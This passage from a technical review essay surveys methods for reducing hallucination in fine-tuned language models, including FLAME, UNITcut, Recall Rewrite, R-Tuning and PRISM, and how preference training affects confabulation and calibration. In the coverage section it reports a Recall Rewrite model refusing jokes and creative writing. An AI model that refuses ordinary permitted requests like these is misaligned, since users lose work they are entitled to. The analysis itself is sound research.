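The model trained on the more accurate demonstrations was less accurate than the other copy. It made about as many correct claims per biography, but two more wrong ones. Gao's argument predicts this, since a writer with documents knows things that the learner doesn't. The same model wrote both sets, so unfamiliar style is a less likely cause than it would be with human writers, although a model with documents may copy their wording. The gap is only 2.2 points on one small model, so the experiment is better evidence that accurate demonstrations don't guarantee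 an accurate model than that they do much harm.

Lin and colleagues then applied the idea to 3,200 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced dataset:

1. A model sorts the prompts by whether they call for facts. A request for a brief history of coffee does, and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't.
2. Prompts that don't call for facts keep their human answers.
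3. For each of the others, the developers show the base model the five most similar prompts with their human answers, then sample ten answers from it.
4. They fine-tune the base model, here Llama 2 70B, on the result.

Step 3 does not check whether the sampled answers are true, though FLAME's later preference-training stage does check facts. Without selection, training the model on its own samples should leave it about as accurate as it was when prompted with examples. The biography experiment is consistent with this, since the model scored 39.1 before training and 37.9 after. The human answers in the prompt may also lead the base model to copy their detail and confidence, including on subjects it knows little about.

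### Cutting the claims the model finds unlikely

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNITcut, a method that edits the expert's answers. UNITcut splits each answer into short claims and estimates the base model's uncertainty about each one. A language model then rewrites the answer without the uncertain claims.

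The estimate comes from token probabilities. At each token $x_t$ of a claim, UNITcut takes the model's most probable alternatives and uses another model to sort them into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that do neither. The uncertainty of claim $c$ is

$$U(c) = 1 - \prod_{t \in c} \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})}$$

In the chapel example, the model's credence is 0.4 for "1887" and a combined 0.6 for other years. If its credence in the rest of the claim is 1, $U$ is 0.6. A continuation that neither confirms nor contradicts the year, such as a remark about the weather on opening day, doesn't count, so the estimate depends less on wording than the ordinary loss does.

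UNITcut removes the most uncertain quarter of the claims in a dataset, whether the model knows nearly all of them or almost none. The probabilities it relies on also depend on the preceding text. Once the expert has written "1887", the model can easily predict a mention of Queen Victoria's Golden Jubilee, which took place that year, so a claim that the villagers built the chapel to mark it could pass as familiar.

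Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B for three passes on long human-written answers, in 16 combinations of model and data. Cutting raised the share of true claims in all 16, both in biographies and in descriptions of a wider range of subjects. When they trained on all of LFRQA, a dataset covering fields such as finance and biomedicine, the share of true claims in Llama's biographies rose from 50.2% to 70.5%, and in Qwen's from 49.6% to 54.4%.

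GPT-4o also judged how informative the answers were. Llama's answers became less informative in every comparison, while Qwen's became more informative in 11 out of 16. But GPT-4o had instructions to ignore whether the answers were true, so invented details counted as information, and some of the information Llama's answers lost may have been false.

### Asking the model about each claim

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared these methods on the same data and added two of their own. The more successful one, Recall Rewrite, tests a claim by asking the base model questions about it. They applied it to about 3,500 English examples from Open Assistant, with Qwen3-4B-Base as the base model and GPT-5 mini for all the other steps.

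One of the prompts asks what dark matter is. The human answer includes the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the known universe. Recall Rewrite handles it as follows:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims. It always keeps those that require no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five questions about the 85% claim, one of which asks roughly what percentage of the universe's matter is dark matter.
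3. The base model answers each question twice. All ten answers give 27%.
4. GPT-5 mini labels each answer as entailing the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it. Here all ten contradict it.
5. A filter decides whether the base model knows the claim.
6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that entail and contradict the claim. The filter keeps the claim only if

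$$\#\{j : e_j \ge 1\} \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j : d_j \ge 1\} \le 2$$

At least two questions must produce a matching answer, in case one question gives the answer away. Up to two may produce a contradiction, in case a question is vague. The dark matter claim has no matching answers and five contradictions, so it fails both conditions, and the rewritten answer leaves it out.

The deleted claim is true. The base model's figure of 27% is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, which is a different quantity. With the claim deleted, fine-tuning no longer trains the model to state a fact it hasn't learned, but the model will probably still output 27% when someone asks.

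The human answers contained 39,853 claims that required stored knowledge, and the filter removed 21% of them. For a larger base model, OLMo 3 7B, it removed 19%. These figures show roughly how much ordinary crowd-written answers go beyond what a small model knows, though the filter makes mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 because answers to three questions named the wrong city, even though nine of the ten answers gave that year. About 5% of the removed claims matched at least six of the ten answers, and 19% were never contradicted.

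### Fewer false claims and fewer true ones

Becker and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people. Their other new method, Evidence Rewrite, has the base model write the answers, as FLAME does, but deletes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. The number of false claims in the table is approximate because it is calculated from the other figures.

| Training data | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Share true (%) |
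|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers (standard SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2 |

Becker and colleagues found no improvement from FLAME's self-written answers. Checking such answers against Wikipedia did help, which suggests that the base model's fabrications were part of the problem. However, they tested only FLAME's SFT stage, on a model far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter one Lin and colleagues used.

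UNITcut removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the true ones. Recall Rewrite removed far more of both. On a second benchmark, WildHalu, which covers 500 subjects, including people, products and places, the share of true claims was 76.6% after standard SFT, 73.0% with FLAME, 81.2% with UNITcut and 84.2% with Recall Rewrite. The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 55 times.

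Most of the refused biographies would have been inaccurate. For the people the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe, the standard model made an average of about 6 true claims and 21 false ones per person. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won *The Voice*. Only one of the 252 refusals was for a person the standard model described mostly correctly. The refusals on WildHalu were less often justified. Eight of the 55 were for subjects on which at least 70% of the standard model's claims were true, including the drug Lovenox, for which all 21 claims were correct.

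Refusing to describe obscure people raises the share of true claims even if the remaining biographies don't improve. To separate this effect from better answers, we can compare the models on only the 248 people both described. There, 48.5% of the standard model's claims were true, compared with 56.3% of the Recall Rewrite model's. So of the 20-point rise in the table, about 12 points come from leaving out difficult people and 8 from better answers about the rest. The Recall Rewrite model's answers were also shorter, averaging 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims, compared with 14.7 and 15.6 for the standard model.

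The model still made things up when it did answer. It described Glaceon, a wingless Pokémon, as having light blue wings, and made more false claims about it than the standard model did.

### What removing unknown claims does by itself

Recall Rewrite deletes unknown claims from the training data and turns 302 answers into refusals. Becker and colleagues ran a version with the same filter but only 100 refusals. That model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and 43.9% of its claims were true, slightly below UNITcut's 45.1%. Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNITcut on biographies therefore seems to depend on the refusal examples. On WildHalu, the version with fewer refusals kept a small lead over UNITcut, at 82.8%.

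Refusal examples don't work by themselves either. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues trained three models on the same prompts, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 answers. They varied only which factual claims they left in the answers.

| Known share of factual claims in training (%) | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | True claims | Share true, biographies (%) | Share true, WildHalu (%) |
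|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 | 84.7 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 | 78.7 |
| 0 | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 | 79.0 |

The models refused 214, 13 and 4 biographies, even though their training data contained the same number of refusals. When the training answers state only facts the model knows, it is trained to refuse when it lacks the facts, but when some answers state unknown facts, it is trained both to refuse and to answer in that situation. Kang and colleagues' randomly placed "I don't know" answers failed in much the same way.

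The experiment supports the idea that unknown claims encourage guessing, but it has weaknesses. Reducing the share of known claims from 50% to zero made almost no difference, although a model trained only on unknown claims should do clearly worse if each one adds to the harm. The answers also got shorter as the share of known claims fell, because there were fewer unknown claims to choose from, which makes it hard to separate the effect of knowledge from that of length.

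Becker and colleagues also report FActScores of 69.9, 38.7 and 38.4 for the three models, but they count every refusal as a perfect answer, so a model that refused everything would score 100. Without the refusals, the averages are about 47, 37 and 38, and the first is still inflated because it leaves out people who are hard to write about.

The share of unknown claims in the training data isn't the only thing that affects how often a model makes things up. About 79% of the factual claims in the original, unedited answers were known, yet the model trained on them did slightly worse than the one trained on no known claims, with 36.0% of its claims true on biographies and 76.6% on WildHalu. This isn't a controlled test, because the datasets also differ in size, wording and number of refusals.

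Using UNITcut to remove some of the claims the model didn't know from the demonstrations reduced its false claims, as Schulman's account predicts. But the UNITcut model still described 497 of the 500 people, and more than half of its claims were false. As Gao's argument suggests, a model also needs examples of abstaining when it lacks the knowledge itself.

### Matching refusals to the model's knowledge

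A simpler way to provide such examples is to label whole questions. *R-Tuning* has the base model answer each training question once and compares the result with the reference answer. The main version keeps the reference answer as the target and adds "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

R-Tuning was tested on whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The score, average precision, is higher when the right answers are the ones the model is most confident in. After one pass of training, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. Many of the gains were under a point, but for LLaMA-13B on exam questions the score rose from 51.9 to 68.9.

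A single answer is a crude test of what a model knows, especially on multiple-choice questions. If a model knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses among four options on the rest, it gets about 15 more right by luck, so about 15 of its 55 "I am sure" labels are on lucky guesses. A variant avoids this by sampling ten answers per question and measuring how much they vary. It labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure", which has the same drawback as UNITcut's fixed quarter.

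Keeping the reference answer also means the model still trains on facts it doesn't know. The added words warn the reader but can't prevent the forgetting that new facts may cause. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses a version that avoids training on unknown facts by replacing those answers with refusals such as "I don't know".

Meta's developers used a related procedure for Llama 3 in 2024. They took passages from the pre-training data, had the model write questions about them and sampled several answers to each. When the answers were consistently detailed but wrong according to the passage, they trained the model to refuse. The model had already seen the passages, so the procedure mainly finds facts that the model failed to learn or can't recall.

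One label for a whole question doesn't suit a long answer that mixes known and unknown facts. Wu and colleagues' other method, UNITref, leaves the expert's answer intact and adds a list of the claims the base model is uncertain about. *LoGU* (2025) also works claim by claim. It uses SFT and then DPO to train models to express uncertainty within a long answer. Both methods preserve more detail than deleting uncertain claims would, but the reader has to check those claims.

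### Changing the loss instead of the answer

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, leave the target text as it is and weaken the training on doubtful facts. They mark the tokens that state facts and give each sentence a risk score, which rises if the sentence relies on an earlier risky one. Their loss adds a penalty for high confidence at those tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{fact}}} \sum_t \alpha_t \big[-\log(1 - p_t)\big]$$

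Here $p_t$ is the probability of the target token, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of factual tokens, and $\alpha_t$ grows with the risk. The penalty applies only when the target token is already the model's top choice and would remain so after the intended reduction.

The SFT term raises $p_t$ and the penalty lowers it. Setting the two gradients equal shows where they balance:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda\, \alpha_t\, N_{\text{SFT}}/N_{\text{fact}}}$$

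where $N_{\text{SFT}}$ is the number of tokens in the ordinary loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and one token in five stating a fact, training pushes the probability towards 0.8 instead of 1. The effect resembles label smoothing applied only to risky facts. But if the model starts by giving "1887" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is switched off until "1887" becomes its top choice, so the model still learns the unfamiliar date. The risk scores also describe how well supported a claim is, which is different from whether the base model knows it.

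PRISM raised the average of three factual benchmarks by 0.5 points on Qwen3-4B, 2.8 on Qwen3-8B and 1.4 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with ordinary SFT. The 0.5-point gain may be noise, because three other values of $\lambda$ gave changes between −0.4 and +0.1 on Qwen3-4B. Two of the benchmarks supply retrieved passages with each question, and the third checks answers against a reference text. They mostly test whether a model uses a source correctly, and provide little evidence about what it invents from memory. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the training answers, so the experiment doesn't test imitation of human experts.

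### Coverage, over-refusal and cost

Whether Recall Rewrite is worth using depends on how much harm a false claim does relative to the good a true one does. On biographies, it produced about 2,500 fewer true claims and 7,000 fewer false ones than standard SFT, so it is the better choice if a false claim does more than about 0.36 times as much harm as a true one does good. Compared with UNITcut, it produced 2,500 fewer true claims but only 4,100 fewer false ones, which raises the threshold to 0.6. It might still suit a medical reference tool, but it might not suit someone looking for leads to check. Developers can also adjust the filter, since stricter settings generally produced fewer but more reliable claims.

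These sums leave out refusals of requests that don't call for facts. On a test of following instructions, the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly for jokes, poems and other creative writing, and its score fell from 57.5% to 54.3%. The training data included a refusal to tell a funny joke. In seven cases GPT-5 mini had replaced an answer with a refusal even though the filter had removed nothing, and in over a hundred it had done so when the filter had removed at most a quarter of the factual claims. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding refusals when the filter has removed no claims, which would fix only the seven cases. Apart from the refusals, general abilities held up fairly well, with the average over four benchmarks, including coding and mathematics, falling from 69.8 to 68.9.

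Processing the dataset with GPT-5 mini cost $44, or about 1.3 cents per example. At that rate, processing the two million prompts used for Olmo 3 Instruct would cost about $25,000, which a large developer could afford. But the base model would also have to generate about 230 million short answers, and developers would have to repeat the work for every new base model because each contains different knowledge. Becker and colleagues consider the method more useful for diagnosis than as a complete recipe for large datasets. They also note that good questions are harder to write for answers that combine many facts or steps of reasoning.

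## Does training on human preferences correct these problems?

Preference training corrects some of these problems, though not reliably. It can make a model decline more questions about things it doesn't know and repeat fewer popular myths. But it can lead the model to pad answers with invented detail, and it tends to make token probabilities less trustworthy. It does little by itself to restore skills that SFT has damaged. Much depends on whether the people or models comparing the answers can recognize when a convincing answer is false.

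### Why comparing a model's own answers might help

SFT trains a model only on text that somebody else wrote, while preference training usually uses the model's own answers. The model generates several, a rater compares them, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Goldberg argued that preference training gives the model negative feedback on its own guesses, which demonstrations can't provide. If the model guesses a year for the village chapel and a rater marks it wrong, training makes that kind of guess less likely. A few guesses will be right, but over many questions invented answers should score badly, and the model should learn to use what it knows or abstain. He also drew on learning theory, where a careless teacher can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples, but not if the learner can propose answers and the teacher truthfully rejects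 the wrong ones.

Goldberg recognized that raters can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it. He suggested first using SFT to teach the model to abstain sometimes, then applying reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, Schulman similarly proposed using demonstrations to teach the model how to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

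Schulman also had two reservations about how OpenAI collected feedback at the time. A ranking shows which answer is better, but not by how much. And raters favor "what's convincing, what sounds right", because they don't always have the information to check a claim.

### How a small bias becomes a strong habit

The usual way to turn comparisons into a training signal is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and the loss for a pair in which raters preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

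$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and trained the reward model on every pair.

If a share $q$ of raters prefers one kind of answer to another, the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The gap therefore reflects how consistently raters prefer an answer, not how much the difference matters. To illustrate Schulman's first reservation, suppose 95% of raters prefer a neat layout to a messy one, but only 60% notice a false date and mark the answer down. The neat layout is then worth 2.9 points of reward, and the correct date is worth 0.4.

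Reinforcement learning then raises the expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When it is small, the optimum magnifies small differences in reward.

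Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to give a confident answer about the chapel and a hedged one. The raters can't check the date, and 60% of them prefer the confident answer. The reward gap is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a confident answer become

$$1 \times e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

to 1. The model began by hedging half the time and now hedges less than 2% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the hedge.

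Careful raters can produce the opposite result. Suppose the model's best guess is right 40% of the time, and raters who check the date prefer a right answer to a hedge 90% of the time and a wrong answer to a hedge 10% of the time. A reward model that doesn't know the date either has to average over the two cases, so it learns that raters prefer the guess $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 42\%$ of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum is then about 25 to 1 in favor of hedging. If the remaining raters don't check and prefer confidence 60% of the time, raters have to check at least 56% of the comparisons before hedging wins. (The percentages are invented.)

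Real training stops well short of this optimum. Human raters scored InstructGPT highest when $\beta$ was about 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02, the same 60% preference would give odds of more than 600 million to 1, and no real model is that lopsided. The example shows the direction and strength of the pressure, but it doesn't predict how often a finished assistant hedges. The formula also explains Goldberg's difficulty, because an answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability at the optimum.

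### InstructGPT made up less than GPT-3 but more than the SFT model

On closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT made up content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is the most quoted evidence for preference training, but InstructGPT went through SFT first, so the comparison doesn't show which stage helped.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post announcing the models, gives results for all three. The figures are percentages and combine three model sizes, from about a billion parameters to 175 billion.

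| | GPT-3 | After SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4 | 7.8 | 17.2 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4 | 20.6 | 41.3 |

InstructGPT's rate is 17.2% here and 21% in the paper, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, SFT reduced these errors and preference training then at least doubled their rate.

The commenter who cited the InstructGPT results against Goldberg relied on the paper's chart. Another commenter replied that the chart was misleading because it pools the model sizes, and read the separate charts as showing that SFT beat InstructGPT only at 175 billion parameters, and by a small margin. That small margin is hard to reconcile with the pooled average gap of 9.4 points. If the three sizes count equally and SFT has no lead at two of them, it must lead by at least 28 points at the largest. SFT's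 overall advantage seems real, but how it varies with model size is less clear.

The SFT model may have added less outside information because its summaries were shorter and had less room for it. On a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model was producing very short or degenerate replies. Preference training may also have encouraged outside information, since raters who compare two summaries may like the one with an extra detail and not check whether the detail came from the source. The closed-domain results don't directly support either explanation.

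These are faithfulness errors, so they provide little evidence about the knowledge gap, and TruthfulQA doesn't test missing knowledge either. Its 817 questions invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. A large base model has probably been trained on both the myth and the correction, so the benchmark measures whether it repeats the myth. SFT did not improve the pooled score, while preference training nearly doubled it.

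More detailed results for the 175-billion-parameter models show how the answers changed. The instruction in the last two columns is to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Such a reply counts as true but not informative. All figures are percentages.

| Model | True | True and informative | True, with instruction | True and informative, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 24.2 |
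| After SFT | 51.5 | 27.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| InstructGPT | 71.2 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 31.5 |

Without the instruction, about 24% of the SFT model's answers were true but uninformative, compared with 2% of InstructGPT's. Preference training seems to have taught the model to give a definite answer, which was usually right on these questions. With the instruction, about 30% of InstructGPT's answers were true but uninformative, so it could still withhold a definite answer when asked to.

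Two things weaken the result. Other models scored these answers, and Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains from reinforcement learning. The smallest InstructGPT model also did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, so the method doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### OLMo 3 learned to decline biographies

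A better test of missing knowledge is to ask the model for biographies of people it may know little about. Becker and colleagues ran this test on three public versions of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, released after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The counts of false claims are approximate because they are calculated from the other figures.

| Stage | Biographies refused (of 500) | True claims | False claims | Share true, biographies (%) | Share true, WildHalu (%) |
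|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7 | 76.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8 | 78.5 |

DPO removed about 40% of the false claims about people and slightly increased the number of true ones. Recall Rewrite, the method that deletes claims the base model doesn't know, had halved the number of true claims when Becker and colleagues applied it to Qwen3. The further gain in the last row comes from a stage that uses automatic checks, so it isn't evidence about preference training.

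Much of the improvement comes from the model refusing to write some biographies. The biographies it did write averaged about 21 false claims both before and after DPO, while true claims rose from 9 to 17. But the 300 people it still described were probably better known than the 200 it refused to describe, so a model would make more true claims about them even without DPO.

Refusals probably don't explain the whole rise from 30.7% to 45.7%. If the SFT model's biographies were all about the same length, leaving out 200 people could produce that rise only if about 93% of the model's claims about them were false. When Recall Rewrite made Qwen3 refuse to write about obscure people, about 78% of the standard model's claims about those people had been false. If OLMo is similar, its remaining answers must also have improved.

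DPO brought no such improvement on WildHalu, which covers a wider range of subjects. The model declined to answer about only 25 of 500 subjects after DPO, compared with 7 before. Its answers contained about 630 more true claims and 340 more false ones, and the share of true claims fell slightly. So DPO taught the model to decline questions about obscure people but did not make its answers about products, places and other subjects more reliable.

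Human raters may have had little to do with OLMo 3's refusals. Ettinger and colleagues built the model's preference pairs from answers written by language models. In the experiment described earlier, they used DPO to train a model to favor Qwen3 32B's answers over those of a very weak model. If Qwen3 32B declines to describe obscure people, OLMo could have learned to refuse from it. This is plausible because the official 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant refused to write 243 of the same 500 biographies, but nobody has tested the explanation by removing refusals from the preference data.

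Changing the demonstrations achieved something similar without preference training. Becker and colleagues trained the OLMo base model with Recall Rewrite, and 47.3% of its biography claims were true, with 120 refusals. The model scored 82.7% on WildHalu, higher than all three official versions, but made only 3,730 true claims about people. They didn't try adding preference training after Recall Rewrite, so it isn't known whether combining the two would produce larger gains.

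### FLAME's preference stage made biographies worse

In FLAME, preference training had the opposite effect on biographies. Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 70B, after SFT on human-written answers from Open Assistant, write four answers to each of about 20,000 prompts. They used the same model to judge which answers followed the instructions best, and used those judgments for DPO.

The resulting model followed instructions much better, winning 73% of comparisons with the SFT model on AlpacaEval. The table gives the average number of claims per answer, for biographies and for 241 AlpacaEval prompts that call for facts. The model in the third row was also trained on preference pairs chosen for factual accuracy. The last row shows Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own assistant.

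| Model | Correct, biographies | Wrong, biographies | Correct, other factual prompts | Wrong, other factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 16.7 | 29.0 |
| SFT, then ordinary DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 22.9 | 34.6 |
| SFT, then DPO with added factual pairs | 23.7 | 30.3 | 23.1 | 28.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 22.3 | 36.4 |

Ordinary DPO added 11.7 claims to the average biography, and 70% of the added claims were wrong, compared with 56% of the claims in the SFT model's biographies. DPO had trained the model to write more, and once it had used up the facts it had learned about a person, it fabricated the rest. On the other factual prompts, slightly more than half of the added claims were correct, so longer answers did less harm where the model had learned more relevant facts.

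Longer answers are the likely link. The average answer on AlpacaEval became 64% longer after DPO, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reward models often give higher scores to longer, more detailed responses. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for actors who started on Broadway. The SFT model lists names, and the DPO model adds details about each person.

The judge in this experiment was a model with the same knowledge as the learner. It could recognize a detailed answer but could not reliably check whether the details were true, much like a rater who can't look anything up. Llama 2 Chat is closer to training with human raters, because Meta trained it with RLHF on its own data. It made the most false claims of the four, but its SFT data also differed, so its results don't isolate the effect of human preferences.

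OLMo and FLAME therefore don't contradict each other. DPO trains a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If the preferred answers decline to describe obscure people, the model can learn to do that. If they are mostly longer, it learns to write at length, even about people who barely appear in its training data. Preference training can correct confabulation only if the comparisons favor answers that avoid it.

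### Whether the model has to write both answers

Preference data can be off-policy just as demonstrations can. DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it still falls if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one becomes one-twentieth as likely. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody has compared. This is a particular risk when the model would almost never have written the preferred answer itself.

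Lin and colleagues extended their small experiment with Llama 2 7B, in which the model wrote biographies with and without retrieved documents, by trying DPO in two ways:

- In one version, the model wrote all the biographies from memory, and an automatic fact-checker picked the preferred and rejected ones. The resulting model made 15.4 correct claims and 20.7 wrong ones per biography, slightly better than after SFT.
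- In the other, the preferred biographies came from the model with documents and the rejected ones from the model without them. The result was 12.7 correct claims and 34.9 wrong ones, compared with 13.5 and 23.7 after SFT on the documented biographies alone.

The preferred texts in the second version were more accurate, but they did far more damage when used in comparisons than as demonstrations. This is probably because the rejected texts were the model's own attempts to write from memory. The two sides differ most obviously in how much specific detail they contain, so DPO pushes the model away from what it would normally write and towards details it doesn't know. Negative feedback made the habit of guessing worse here, although Goldberg expected it to cure the habit.

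The documented biographies came from outside the model's normal output and also contained facts it didn't know, so the experiment doesn't show that the preferred text must be on-policy. DPO on other models' answers did help in the OLMo experiment, but its benchmarks lean towards reasoning, where an unfamiliar solution doesn't usually depend on an unfamiliar fact.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared preference methods more broadly in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Methods that sampled from the current model, or that actively lowered the probability of bad answers, did better than methods that only imitated good answers from a fixed dataset. Sampling from the current model helped most when the starting model rarely gave the best answers. They measured reward, however, and a model's reward can rise while it makes up more facts, as happened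 with Lin and colleagues' model.

RLHF largely removes the mismatch between human-written text and the model's own. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were between answers from the SFT models, and during reinforcement learning the model trained on text it had just generated. *RL's Razor* suggests that training on the model's own text should also disturb other skills less than SFT does. DPO on a fixed set of answers from other models does not guarantee these benefits.

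### Raters who reward confidence

The example's 60% preference for confident answers was invented, but there is evidence that raters lean this way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had models write more and less assertive answers and asked people to mark the errors. People noticed fewer factual errors when the writing was more assertive. Factual accuracy also had too little weight in the overall preference scores. Such a bias could explain why the RLHF version of GPT-3 sounded more certain in Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' tests.

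Reward models can pick up the same bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whether or not the answers were good. They reduced the problem by adding confidence statements to the reward model's training data, so that it learned to favor high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

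Raters can also favor hedging. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of what one knows, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked a simple question with a fairly clear answer, it could reply that there was no single answer and list several. The researchers suspect that the contractors rewarded hedging in general and the reward model learned to do the same. Instructions can therefore reverse the bias, but a general preference for hedging is no more useful than one for confidence, because the right wording depends on what the model knows, which raters can't see.

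Human judgments are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose judgments were not in its training data about 70% of the time. This noise matters more for a rare error in a long answer than for tone or layout, which are visible in every comparison.

### Why probabilities become less reliable

Preference training can damage calibration even when raters check every fact. Suppose the model's credences for the chapel's opening date are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, as before, and its token probabilities match them. Raters prefer a right date to a wrong one 90% of the time and are evenly split between two wrong ones. A reward model with the same credences predicts that raters will prefer "1887" to "1878" with probability

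$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.54$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, that slight preference multiplies the odds between the two dates by about 5. Repeating the calculation for the other dates gives "1887" a probability of about 85% at the optimum, although it is still right only 40% of the time. This happens without any error by the raters, because the objective rewards the model for giving its best answer more often. The probability of an answer therefore no longer shows how likely it is to be right.

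The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that expected calibration error on a subset of MMLU exam questions rose from 0.7 percentage points in the pretrained model to 7.4 after post-training. Post-training included both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't show how much preference training contributed.

Tan and colleagues' results for Olmo 2, which separate the training stages, suggest that SFT causes most of the damage to token probabilities and later training adds to it, though stated confidence can improve. The model is small and the test covers only trivia, so the stages' relative effects may differ for other models and tasks.

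A developer who needs a measure of uncertainty might therefore do better to use the base model's probabilities, or to train the model directly to state its confidence, than to rely on general preference training to fix the model's calibration.

### Lost skills and lost facts

The InstructGPT results on forgetting are discouraging. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning against the reward model lowered scores on several public benchmarks, which they call an alignment tax. The table shows scores on three of these benchmarks for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no solved examples in the prompt. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a supplied passage. Higher scores are better.

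| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | With pre-training text mixed in (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

SFT lowered all three scores, and preference training lowered them further. What helped was to keep training on ordinary pre-training text at the same time, by adding the log-probability of that text to the objective:

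$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\ln \pi(z)\big]$$

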